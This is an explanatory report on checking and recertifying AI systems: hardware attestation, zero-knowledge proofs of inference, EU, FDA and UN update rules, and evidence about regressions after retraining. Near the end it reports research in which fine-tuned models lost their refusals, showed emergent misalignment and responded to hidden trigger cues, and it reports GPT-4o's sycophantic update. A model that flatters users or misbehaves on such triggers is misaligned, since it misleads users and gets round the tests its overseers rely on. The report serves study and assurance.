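4. The customer's computer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one on the certificate.

Large models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), which need the same protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes machines in which the main processor and the GPUs each provide a report. The GPUs release the keys for their encrypted connections only after the whole chain of reports passes.

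This protection slows a model only slightly. Cai and colleagues measured a model with 8 billion parameters on one GPU and found that protection reduced its output by 15% when it handled one request at a time, but by less than 3% when it handled 64. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), encrypting the connection between the processor and the GPU barely slows models with 70 billion parameters.

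The hash covers only what the processor measured. If the program loads its parameters or system prompt after it starts, the program has to check their hashes, and the assessor has to read its code to confirm that it does. A provider could also run one protected machine for inspectors and send customers to other machines. To prevent this, the processor's report should include the key that encrypts the customer's connection.

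Everyone who relies on the attestation report still has to trust the chip manufacturer. According to Song, this includes trusting the manufacturer's secret keys, the chip's built-in software and its resistance to attacks that infer secrets from timing or power use. Physical security matters too, because the machine is in the provider's own building and the provider's honesty is in question. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence is less reliable if the list of approved software is out of date. Attestation can show that a safety filter was running, but not that the filter works.

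### Proving where an answer came from

With a zero-knowledge proof, a provider can show that a particular answer came from a particular model without revealing the parameters or trusting a chip manufacturer:

1. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the parameters as a hash does but hides them. The assessor confirms that the commitment belongs to the certified model.
2. The model answers a question, and the provider records the intermediate results.
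3. A proving program uses this record to construct a proof that the committed parameters turn this question into this answer.
4. The customer's computer checks the proof against the commitment, the question and the answer.

A verifier can use random numbers to check a model's arithmetic with far less computation than running the model takes. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Multiplying two matrices A and B, each with 4,096 rows and columns, takes about 69 billion multiplications by the ordinary method. To check a claimed result C, a verifier can choose a random column of numbers r and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes about 50 million multiplications. If C is wrong, the two results almost certainly differ. Proof systems combine such checks with commitments so that the verifier never sees the parameters.

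Checking a proof takes a few seconds at most, but constructing one takes longer. zkLLM (2024) took 803 seconds for one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. *Sable* (2026) reports proofs for a model with 32 billion parameters that take 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token than zkLLM's, partly because of a faster GPU. At that rate, a question and answer totalling 1,000 tokens would take about 15 to 25 seconds. However, *Sable* does not yet hide the parameters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) gives published proving times for various systems of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, or 20 seconds to 15 minutes for the same exchange.

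Commercial services are starting to appear, but their providers publish little about the computing resources they require. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* examines the launch of one called Attestable, which demonstrated its proofs on Gemma 4 31B. The announcement gave neither the proving time nor the memory required, and the proofs were limited to 16,000 tokens, a sixteenth of what the model can normally handle.

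Providers can save work by proving only a random sample of the computation, as long as they commit to all of it before learning which parts the sample includes. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applied this to a 70-billion-parameter model, but only in one run. Most systems before Song's prove a whole-number version of the model, while real services use rounded decimals, so the proof concerns a slightly different model from the one the service runs. Song's method solves this by checking samples of the actual computation and allowing for rounding.

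The amount of sampling determines how much cheating the method can miss. If half of the computation is wrong, a random sample of 105 pieces has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁵ chance of missing every error. Even a provider that makes 2⁶⁴ attempts has less than a one in a trillion chance of succeeding. But Song's default settings guarantee detection only when at least half of the computation is wrong, so a provider could skip almost half of the work every time. Lowering that threshold to 10% means that proving takes about 6.6 times as much computation. The method is still slow. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU.

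A customer who accepts such a proof still relies on the cryptography, the program that checks the proof and the assessor who confirmed that the commitment matches the certified model. The proof does not show that the answer is correct, or that a web page the model used was genuine.

### Choosing a check for three products

For a medical device with fixed software, such as a scanner that looks for tumours using its own computer, a hash of the complete software is enough for routine inspections. The device should refuse to start any software without a valid signature. A hospital technician can then run 50 stored scans and compare the results with those the assessor recorded. Karvonen and colleagues note that software designed for repeatable arithmetic gives identical results on identical hardware, so the technician can require an exact match. A statistical test would be less precise, and a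 zero-knowledge proof would add computation without giving the hospital any information it needs.

A fleet of 100,000 driverless cars is too large to inspect one by one, but the authority can inspect a random sample. By the rule of three, if 300 randomly chosen cars all have the right software, the authority can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the fleet has something else. That could still be almost 1,000 cars, and the inspections would not show which. The UN's vehicle rules already provide an identification number for approved software, but a car could display the right number while running the wrong program. Each car should therefore have a security chip that hashes the software at every start and sends the authority the signed result. The authority can use physical inspections to check that the chips' reports are accurate.

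Attestation is the best main check for the bank's assistant, because it covers every answer with little overhead and can include the prompt and filters. The bank can add hourly checks with tied prompts as an inexpensive alarm that does not depend on the hardware. An assessor with a copy of the model can also replay a random sample of customers' conversations.

Proving every answer would be too expensive for most banks. Based on published figures, a bank handling 10,000 exchanges a day of 1,000 tokens each would need between 3 and 104 machines running around the clock. Proofs make more sense for the few answers that customers dispute. If the provider refuses both attestation and replay, the bank can detect that the service has changed but cannot confirm that it ever matched the certificate. The bank would then do better to run an openly available model on its own machines, where the assessor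 can inspect the files.

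## Deciding which updates need a new approval

A changed hash proves that a device no longer runs the certified program, but not that the change matters, so someone has to decide that for every update. If regulators required a full new approval each time, hospitals would have to keep using a scanner with a known security hole until the assessor finished. But a maker could replace the whole program the day after approval and keep the certificate if regulators never required a new one.

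The conflict between certifying a product and updating it is older than machine learning. Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher, described it in the assurance chapter of his textbook Security Engineering. Makers of cars and medical devices traditionally tested a design thoroughly before sale and then left it alone, while makers of phones and computers sent out security patches for years. A car or an infusion pump that connects to a network needs both thorough testing and regular patches. Until an assessor approves a patch, customers can only keep the certified version, which is still vulnerable, or install the patch and use a version that isn't certified.

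Retraining makes the conflict worse because the assessor has no short list of changes to re-check. Under the EU's AI Act, whether a change needs a new approval depends on its effects. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a list of changes in advance, and the UN's vehicle rules require authorities to audit how a manufacturer handles its updates.

### The AI Act: judging a change by its effects

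Article 3(23) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a substantial modification. For a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use, the definition comes down to two questions:

1. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment? If so, it is not a substantial modification.
2. If not, does the change affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy and human oversight, or alter its intended purpose? Either effect makes it substantial.

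Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with its current customer. The same article exempts changes in systems that continue to learn in use if the provider determined those changes at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires a detailed description of such changes and of the technical measures that will keep the system compliant.

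The Act's preamble gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. These examples don't help much in deciding whether a retrained system needs a new approval, because retraining usually changes neither the operating system nor the architecture.

The provider applies the test first. If a notified body issued the certificate under Annex VII, the provider must tell that body about any intended change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether the change needs a full assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. But most providers of stand-alone systems assess their own systems, so they also judge whether their own updates are substantial. If they decide an update is substantial, they must repeat the assessment.

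### The FDA: approving a list of changes in advance

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is a list of future changes, with tests for each, that the FDA approves together with a device. The maker can then introduce each listed change without another marketing submission. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan have three parts:

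- A description of the planned modifications. "Retrain the model to read images from portable X-ray machines" is specific enough to review, and "improve performance" is not.
- A protocol for developing, validating and introducing them. It covers where the new data will come from, how the maker will retrain, which tests the new version must pass and how the update will reach users.
- An assessment of their impact, meaning the benefits and risks of each change and how the protocol limits the risks.

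A plan can cover better performance or new kinds of input, but it cannot change the device's intended use. For example, a plan cannot turn a program that looks for pneumonia into one that looks for lung cancer.

If a retrained version fails one of the tests in the protocol, the maker may not install it under the plan. The existing version stays in use while the maker either retrains within the protocol's limits or asks the FDA to review the new version in an ordinary submission. Lowering the pass mark would change the plan, which normally requires a submission too.

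### One retraining under both rules

In a hypothetical example, a program flags adult chest X-rays that show signs of pneumonia. At approval, its sensitivity is 92%, meaning it flags 92 of every 100 patients who have pneumonia. Its specificity is 88%, meaning it leaves 88 of every 100 patients without pneumonia unflagged. Hospitals then start using portable bedside X-ray machines, which take blurrier images, so the maker retrains the program on 20,000 of these images.

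In the maker's test, overall sensitivity rises to 94% and specificity stays at 88%. But among the 200 patients over 75 with pneumonia, the new version misses 26, compared with 18 for the old one, so sensitivity for this group falls from 91% to 87%.

Suppose the technical documentation under the AI Act includes "retraining on images from additional machines, with a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 85%". The maker can argue that it planned this change and that both results are within the limits. An assessor can reply that the maker planned for new machines, not for worse results in old people, and that limits on average results do not ensure continued compliance. It is also unclear whether the exemption in Article 43(4) applies, because it is for systems that continue to learn in use and this maker retrained its program in a laboratory. The definition in Article 3(23)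 has no such restriction, so planned retraining is probably exempt too.

If the assessor prevails, the next dispute is over whether the update affects compliance. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy. Overall accuracy has improved, and the eight additional misses among 200 patients could be due to chance. It is also unclear whether an improvement would count, because the definition refers to a change that "affects" compliance rather than one that reduces it.

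The intended purpose may have changed too, because doctors use portable machines mainly for patients who are too ill to move. These patients are included if the documentation gives the intended patients as "adults in hospital", but not if it gives them as "adults who can stand for an X-ray". In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) recommends that providers describe the intended purpose more precisely and in testable terms. That would settle whether the purpose covers these patients, but not the question about the over-75s.

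Under the FDA's rule, the outcome depends on what the plan contains. Suppose the plan lists portable machines and requires that no age group lose more than three percentage points of sensitivity. The new version exceeds that limit by one point, so the maker has to keep the old one, even though the eight misses may be due to chance. If the plan had no limit for age groups, the maker could install the new version immediately.

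| Result of the retraining | Under the AI Act | With an FDA plan |
|---|---|---|
| Listed change, every limit met, age limit included | No new assessment | Maker installs it |
| Over-75s lose four points, plan has an age limit | Outside the plan, so a new assessment if compliance is affected | Old version stays |
| Over-75s lose four points, plan has no age limit | Open to dispute | Maker installs it |
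| Maker also offers the program for children | New assessment | New submission |

Both rules require judgement, but at different times. FDA reviewers make their judgements before anyone has seen the retrained version, so nobody can adjust the limits to fit the result. They also have to think of the over-75s in advance. Under the AI Act, much of the judgement comes afterwards, when the results are known and the provider has an update it wants to release.

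The plan's protocol should also limit the number of attempts or require new patients for each one, because a maker that keeps retraining may eventually pass the test by luck.

### Why few makers have a plan

In a research letter in JAMA Health Forum, Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis found that only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a predetermined change control plan (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*).

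The researchers looked for four elements in each of the 43 plans: a list of modifications (found in 90%), a protocol (83%), a scheme for notifying users (74%) and an impact assessment (72%). All four appeared in 72%, or about 31 plans. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the remaining plans are incomplete or the FDA's public records leave out some of their contents. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) cites audits of FDA submissions that found a persistent lack of the technical detail needed to evaluate changes.

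Dabek and colleagues consider the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and attribute it to unidentified barriers. Inexperience is probably not the main barrier, since makers with differing levels of experience obtained plans. Timing may explain part of the low uptake, because the FDA issued its final guidance in December 2024, when two of the study's three years were almost over.

Many makers may also have no use for a plan. Some sell a fixed program that they do not intend to retrain, and the FDA's ordinary rules already allow minor changes without a submission. Others would have to do extra work before the first sale, planning for changes that may never happen and setting pass marks they cannot easily relax later. A small company might sensibly prefer to launch first and file a second submission if it needs one.

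A follow-up study could distinguish between these explanations by checking how often the makers of the other 751 devices later filed submissions for retrained versions. If they filed often, a plan would have saved both them and the FDA work. If they rarely filed, either they had little to update or the cost of a submission put them off, and interviews could show which.

### UN Regulation 156: auditing the update process

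Car manufacturers send out updates too often for an authority to examine each one from the beginning. UN Regulation 156, which the EU applies to new cars, therefore starts with the manufacturer's procedures:

1. An authority audits the software update management system, the procedures by which the manufacturer prepares, checks and records updates. If they are adequate, the authority issues a certificate that lasts up to three years.
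2. Before each update, the manufacturer works out which cars will receive it and whether it affects any system that has a type approval.
3. If the update affects nothing that a type approval covers, the manufacturer records the reasons and installs it.
4. If it does, the manufacturer applies to the approval authority, which can extend the existing approval or require a new one.
5. After an extension or a new approval, the manufacturer gives the software a new identification number, the RXSWIN. The X stands for the UN regulation concerned, so steering software approved under Regulation 79 has an R79SWIN. The car must protect this number from tampering, and inspectors must be able to read it through a standard connection.

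The number changes only when the approval changes, so two cars can display the same number and run different programs if the manufacturer decided that the difference did not affect the approval. A hash would distinguish the programs, but an inspector would still need the manufacturer's records to learn why one approval covers both.

The second step is the hardest one for machine learning. When separate programs handle steering and the radio, an engineer can show that a radio update doesn't affect the steering. If a single neural network does all the driving, retraining it to handle roundabouts better may also change how it brakes for cyclists. The manufacturer then cannot rule out an effect on the approved behaviour without retesting much of it.

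### Eighteen months for one driver assistance system

On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, became the first in the EU to approve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) Supervised. The system takes over many driving tasks, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. The assessment took more than 18 months. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, its own testing took over 3,000 hours and included more than 1,000 runs on test tracks and public roads. RDW also checked how Tesla had collected its data, some of which came from 1.8 million kilometres of driving with the system in Europe.

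One reason for the effort is that existing rules did not fit the technology. In *ADAS L2 developments* (2026), Gouweleeuw and Mostert of the RDW explain that end-to-end systems use one large model to turn sensor data directly into control signals. Engineers sometimes cannot make such a model keep to the specific limits in UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance, and traditional repeatable tests suit it poorly. Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law allows exemptions for new technology if the manufacturer provides test results showing that it is at least as safe as technology that meets the rules. Tesla documented its compliance with more than 400 requirements under Regulation 171 and the exemptions, according to Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands*.

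The approval requires Tesla to report safety-critical incidents and submit regular performance reports, which the law requires at least once a year but RDW has for now demanded every month. In an explanation published after a parliamentary debate on 16 June, RDW stated that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with no relevant incidents. By the rule of three, that supports a claim of fewer than one such incident per 8 million kilometres. This rate applies to the system and an attentive driver together, and it is weak evidence about deaths, since US drivers average about 119 million kilometres per death.

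In the United States, Tesla can release new versions without prior approval because manufacturers certify their own cars. RDW stresses that European cars run different software, which is not comparable with the American version. Gouweleeuw and Mostert note that in Europe the authority examines how each software update affects the exemptions. This makes sense because RDW granted the exemptions on evidence about how a particular model drives, and retraining produces a different model.

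The first publicly reported changes to the approved system were much easier to judge than a retrained model would be. In November 2026, RDW announced that it had approved several changes, including a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving. Drivers could previously let the car exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, and the update cut this to 10%. On an 80 km/h road, the highest setting fell from 120 km/h to 88 km/h. Tesla had requested the changes, according to Afonso's *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026).

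RDW concluded that the update would not harm the system's driving or have unexpected effects, and that the approval did not need amending. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), it informed the nine other EU countries that had adopted its approval by then. Lowering a speed cap restricts the system to behaviour it was already capable of, so most of the original evidence still applies. A retrained model, however, might behave in ways that no one tested during those 18 months.

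The approval is still provisional, even in the Netherlands. A committee of EU member states will vote on it on 15 December, after a postponement reported in The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). Approval requires the votes of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that France will vote in favour, after Tesla tightened its driver monitoring and cut the speed margin. Germany's transport ministry also supports prompt approval, according to BMV's *Aktueller Stand bei der Genehmigung eines Tesla-Assistenzsystems*. A rejection would invalidate the Dutch approval and those of nearly a dozen other countries.

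Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission wants further safety changes before EU-wide approval. The member states will therefore decide on a system that has already changed since April and may have to change again. They have to rely on RDW's judgement that the differences are small, and they have good reason to ask for the evidence for it.

### Faster releases and a threshold based on computing

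Language models change much faster than this. The UK AI Security Institute compared eight models, including three that Anthropic released in 2026 after Claude Mythos 5. An 18-month assessment of Mythos 5 would have been far from finished when those three came out.

This pace also affects makers of products that do need an assessment. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI system built on another company's general-purpose model falls under two sets of duties, one for the model's provider and one for the system's. Suppose a company sells a high-risk hiring tool that runs on a hosted language model, and the host replaces the model every four months. The company has to decide three times a year whether a change it did not make and cannot inspect is a substantial modification.

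The company could plan for this in its first assessment by stating that any new model must pass a fixed set of tests before the tool uses it. This plan would be weaker than the one for the X-ray program because the new model's design and training data would not exist yet, so the plan would depend almost entirely on the tests.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. This is easy to check, but computing is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour changes. If the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and each token takes the same amount of computing, another company would have to train it on more than 5 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. Ten million well-chosen tokens, 1/500,000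 of that amount, could be enough to change how the model answers medical questions.

Afdideh and colleagues cite a similar objection by Hacker and Holweg, who argue that the threshold may miss methods such as editing individual facts in a model or altering its internal activity as it runs. These methods can change a model's behaviour substantially with almost no computing. Afdideh and colleagues list 48 techniques for changing a trained model and classify each by what it alters, its goal, the data it needs, how long the change lasts, how much of the model it affects and the type of model. A provider could use this classification to tell an assessor exactly what it did. The provider would still have to measure the effect, because the same technique can correct a wrong date or remove a model's tendency to refuse requests for dangerous advice.

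### When a changed system becomes a new one

The test for a substantial modification assumes that someone can tell whether an updated system is still the one that passed. Andrea Ferrario, a researcher in Zurich, treats this as a question of identity and adapts an answer from the philosophy of artefacts. On this account, a system remains the same over time if three things do:

- its function, such as sorting emergency patients by priority;
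- its trustworthiness profile, which is the set of requirements it has to meet, such as accuracy, fairness and explanations that doctors can use;
- its trustworthiness level, a measure of how well it meets them.

Ferrario gives the example of a hospital triage system. An outbreak of a respiratory disease changes the mix of patients, and the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month. The provider also adds new fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's own engineers make changes that the provider does not oversee. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists that the system is the same, but many clinicians disagree. Unless the provider had planned these changes, the clinicians are probably right by Ferrario's criteria, because the new constraints and explanations change what the system has to do well.

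The account is useful because it covers more than accuracy, which would not have revealed the problem in this case. Taken literally, though, it is too strict. If the level must stay the same, a system that becomes safer counts as a new system and needs a new assessment, which would discourage improvements. A certifier could instead require the level to stay at or above a stated minimum. Ferrario also combines all the requirements into one level, so gains in some can hide a loss in another, as with the X-ray program's results for over-75s. A certifier would do better to set a separate minimum for each requirement.

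Identity also matters when several copies of a system are in use at the same time. The provider in Ferrario's example has licensed its system to twelve healthcare institutions. If each retrains its copy on its own patients, there may soon be twelve different systems under one certificate. Ferrario argues that the AI Act has no criterion of its own for deciding when two copies count as the same, and mostly leaves the question to sector-specific rules. Without such a criterion, an assessor cannot tell whether a failure in one hospital is evidence against the other eleven copies. The provider could avoid the problem by retraining centrally and sending every hospital the same version, but that version would fit each hospital's patients less well.

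### What users can see of an update

An update that needs no new approval can still make a system harder to use safely. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, describe how people learn from experience when to trust a system, and how an update can make that experience outdated without their noticing. Update opacity, a term from Hatherley's earlier work, means that expert users cannot explain why the current version gives a different answer from the previous one for the same input.

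Suppose the old and new versions of the X-ray program are each right on 900 of 1,000 images. If they never fail on the same image, they disagree on 200 images. A radiologist may have learned that the old version often fails on patients with pacemakers, and may check their images more carefully. If the new version reads those images well but fails on patients with scarred lungs, the radiologist will be careful with the wrong images, even though the accuracy on the label hasn't changed.

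Users told about every change would soon stop reading the notices. Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds, so that a user hears about a change only when it is large enough to affect how that user should rely on the system. The choice of what to measure matters as much as the level that triggers a notice. In the pacemaker case, a threshold on the share of changed answers, or on results for each type of patient, would alert the radiologist, but a threshold on overall accuracy would not.

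Current US practice relies heavily on documents to tell users about updates. Of the plans in Dabek and colleagues' study that included a way to notify users, 70% used changes to labelling or instructions, 33% used notices in the program itself and 30% used direct messages. A doctor treating an emergency patient is unlikely to reread the instructions. A short notice beside the first few affected images would take more work to build, but the doctor would see it while reading those images.

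Makers can also aim for update compatibility, which Ferrario and Hatherley mention. This means constraining an update so that the system keeps behaving as before where continuity matters. However, a version that must agree with its predecessor in many cases has less room to improve.

### Agents that change without an update

An AI agent plans and carries out a series of actions, such as searching a database and sending emails, with little human involvement. Some agents keep a memory of earlier tasks and adjust to the results of their actions. Their behaviour can therefore change over time even if their parameters, code and version number stay the same.

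A hiring agent might rank applicants and record which of its suggestions recruiters reject. If the recruiters in one office often reject people with career gaps, the agent may gradually rank such applicants lower, which would disadvantage many parents. After six months, it may treat applicants differently from the version the provider assessed, even though nobody has released an update.

The AI Act's definition covers any change to a system after it goes on the market, so a change to the agent's memory could plausibly count. The provider can reply that it planned for the agent to learn from recruiters and documented this. But a plan for the agent to learn, with no further detail, doesn't limit what it may learn. The provider also has to show that the agent remains compliant, which requires being able to find out what changed.

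Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. This follows from how the test works, because a provider that cannot establish what changed cannot show that it planned the change or that the change did not affect compliance. They also note that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents or on behaviour that changes during use.

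It does not rule out agents with memory. The provider could store the hiring agent's memory in a readable form, save a dated copy every week and treat each copy as a new version. It could then test the agent with each copy on the same 500 applications and restore the previous copy if applicants with career gaps had dropped in the ranking. Nannini and colleagues say providers should begin with a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. The hiring agent's inventory would have to include the recruiters' rejections, because they change its behaviour.

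## Judging an updated system by evidence from its predecessor

Suppose a driverless car has completed 300 million miles without a death, and the maker then installs new software. Strictly, that record applies only to the old software. Under the safety standard IEC 61508, past operation counts as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions of use. By this rule, a car with monthly updates would never have more than a month's record. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, argue that the rule wastes relevant evidence, because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable.

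An assessor can use evidence about the old version to calculate a minimum level of confidence in the new one. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that the old version meets its limit, and each update has an independent 5% chance of causing a regression, which is a loss of performance or safety. The new version meets the limit if the old one did and the update caused no regression, so the assessor can be at least 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, confident in it. After ten updates, this minimum falls to 0.95¹¹, or about 57%. If the risks are not independent, it falls to 45%. The true probability may be higher, because a version that has become slightly worse can still meet the limit.

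### When a long record supports the new version

In *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (2022), Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini of City, University of London, use conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method described earlier, to work out when an old record can support a stronger claim. They add the assumption of "unconditional improvement", which means that whatever the old version's true failure rate, there is a probability φ that the new version's rate is no higher.

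The words "whatever the old version's true failure rate" are essential. Salako and colleagues had earlier studied weaker assumptions, such as an overall probability φ that the new version is no worse, and found that a very long clean record for the old version could then reduce confidence in the new one. In an invented example, an assessor is 95% sure that a new car is no worse than the old one. The other 5% is the chance that the old car practically never kills anyone and the new one is dangerous. Otherwise, both cars kill one person per billion miles. If the old car then drives five billion miles without a death, it is probably near-perfect, and the probability that the new car is dangerous rises from 5% to 89%. Unconditional improvement rules this out, because the doubt about the new car stays at 5% however good the old car turns out to be.

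In the theorem, p is again the limit in the claim, ε is the engineering goal, and n is the number of miles the new version has driven without a failure. As the old version's clean record grows without limit, the lowest possible confidence that the new version meets p approaches

φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The earlier formula for a car with no predecessor is the same, except that it uses θ, the prior confidence that the car meets the engineering goal, instead of φ. A long enough record from the predecessor therefore lets the assessor start from confidence in the change (φ) instead of confidence in the design (θ). This helps when φ is larger than θ, which the researchers expect to be common because an added safety channel rarely makes a system less safe, while learned systems often fail more than their makers want.

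Suppose the assessor is 70% sure that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers and 95% sure that an update makes it no worse. The claim is that the updated car is at least as safe as human drivers, who cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

| Miles without a death, new version | Confidence without the old record | Confidence with a very long old record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 95% |
| 100 million | 87% | 98% |
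| 200 million | 95% | 99.4% |
| 300 million | 98% | 99.8% |

Without the old record, the new version would need 194 million miles to reach 95%. The old record helps most on the day of release, when the authority has to decide, and helps less as the new version builds up its own record. But the theorem describes an unlimited old record, and the researchers left the complete solution for shorter ones to later work. Once the old record is long enough, more miles from the old version add almost nothing, so the result depends mainly on φ.

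### Why "probably no worse" is hard to justify after retraining

Some changes justify a high φ by their design. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent monitor that can trigger a safety action but cannot prevent one, so the new system fails only in situations where the old one would also have failed. The bank's price-list check has the same property if it can only block answers, because it then can't introduce new wrong fees. φ is still below 100%, since engineers can make mistakes when they add a monitor.

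Retraining gives no such assurance. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive releases of open language models from four families. In the five updates they mainly studied, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points, but each new model failed on some problems that its predecessor had solved. On one set of programming problems, the old models solved between 43 and 125 of the usable problems, and the new models got 10 to 17 of those wrong, which was at least 8% in every update.

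Sheng and Lu also looked for a way to predict which answers would get worse. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions, while measures of how far the update had shifted the model's probabilities helped more often with code and hard mathematics. Only one of three trials that sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. The gains were limited because the old model got some answers wrong that the new one would have got right.

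An assessor can still believe that a retrained system is better on average, but the evidence has to come from how often comparable updates have made things worse. To support a φ of 95% with 95% confidence, the maker would need 59 comparable updates without a regression, and would need to have measured the relevant failure after each one. That is feasible for wrong card fees but not for deaths, because each of the 59 versions would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles.

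### One recipe, 59 results

Retraining can produce a worse model even when the method and data stay the same. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) use "recipe" to mean everything that determines the result of training except chance: the starting model, the data, the procedure and the software. Each run of a recipe uses a new random seed. In their experiment, the seed determined which examples the model saw, their order, and the starting values of any new parameters.

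They trained language models to recognise whether an answer to a question was made up. Nine models and four amounts of training data gave 36 recipes, and they ran each one 59 times, for 2,124 runs. A run failed if the resulting model scored below 70%; guessing would score 50%. One recipe averaged 88.4%, well above the threshold, but almost none of its runs scored near that average. Most scored about 97%, while 12 of the 59 fell below 70%, some of them close to 50%.

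Of the 27 recipes whose average passed the 70% bar, 15 failed in more than 10% of their runs. The usual documentation would not reveal this. Choi and colleagues examined a sample of 300 fine-tuned models (existing models trained further, usually on a smaller set of examples) on the sharing site Hugging Face. None of the descriptions included a training failure rate, and only three included results from more than one run.

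Researchers have proposed that makers count failed training runs, including those they discard, and publish an upper limit on the failure rate. If no runs fail, a maker needs 22 to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 10%. It needs 59 for 95% confidence and a 5% limit, and 459 for 99% confidence and a 1% limit. For the models in the study, 59 runs took between seven minutes and 2.6 hours on the researchers' hardware, but this many runs would be impractical for a maker whose training takes weeks.

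Choi and colleagues connect their proposal to the FDA's change control plans, through which the agency in effect approves a recipe before anyone has run it. Testing each new version should still catch a model that has collapsed to guessing, so repeated runs matter most where some versions go untested or the test is too weak to detect the failure. Repeated runs on old data are also much less informative about new data. The recipe for BERT-base, a small language model, never failed in 59 runs on question answering, but it failed in 20 of 29 runs on dialogues and 5 of 29 on summaries. Makers often retrain because they have new data, and they would have to repeat the runs for each such update.

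### Training on one subject can change behaviour on another

A new version can do well on the task its developers trained it for but become worse at something they did not try to change. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), even small amounts of harmless training data can have this effect. A bank that fine-tunes its assistant on polite, accurate answers about card fees therefore cannot assume that the assistant will refuse dangerous requests as reliably as before.

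In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a stranger effect, which they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models to write code with security holes without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that models trained on secure code did not do this, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for teaching purposes. The harm therefore seems to come more from what the examples imply about the writer's intentions than from the code itself.

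*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it in both of their training runs, and three more showed it in just one. If a maker trained one of those three only once and found nothing, the random seed might be the reason. The study also found that models that started out better aligned tended to deteriorate more, so a predecessor's good behaviour is poor protection against this kind of regression.

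Ordinary tests can also overlook the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave bad answers at most 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 at most 2.1%. The researchers then repeated the questions but told the models to format their answers as Python code. With 20% insecure code in the training data, bad answers rose to 22% for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4.1.

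In another experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave no bad answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were bad when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Dubiński and colleagues also found that models could still misbehave in response to such cues after further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. These experiments used deliberately harmful data, which a careful maker would try to exclude, but they are still a reason to test an update with questions that resemble its new training data, even when the questions are about unrelated subjects.

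### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented regression in a widely used language model came from an update that its maker expected to be subtle. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million users a week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks it had gone through:

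| Check before release | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | No release test measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it | People may like flattery |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off | They did not explicitly flag sycophancy |

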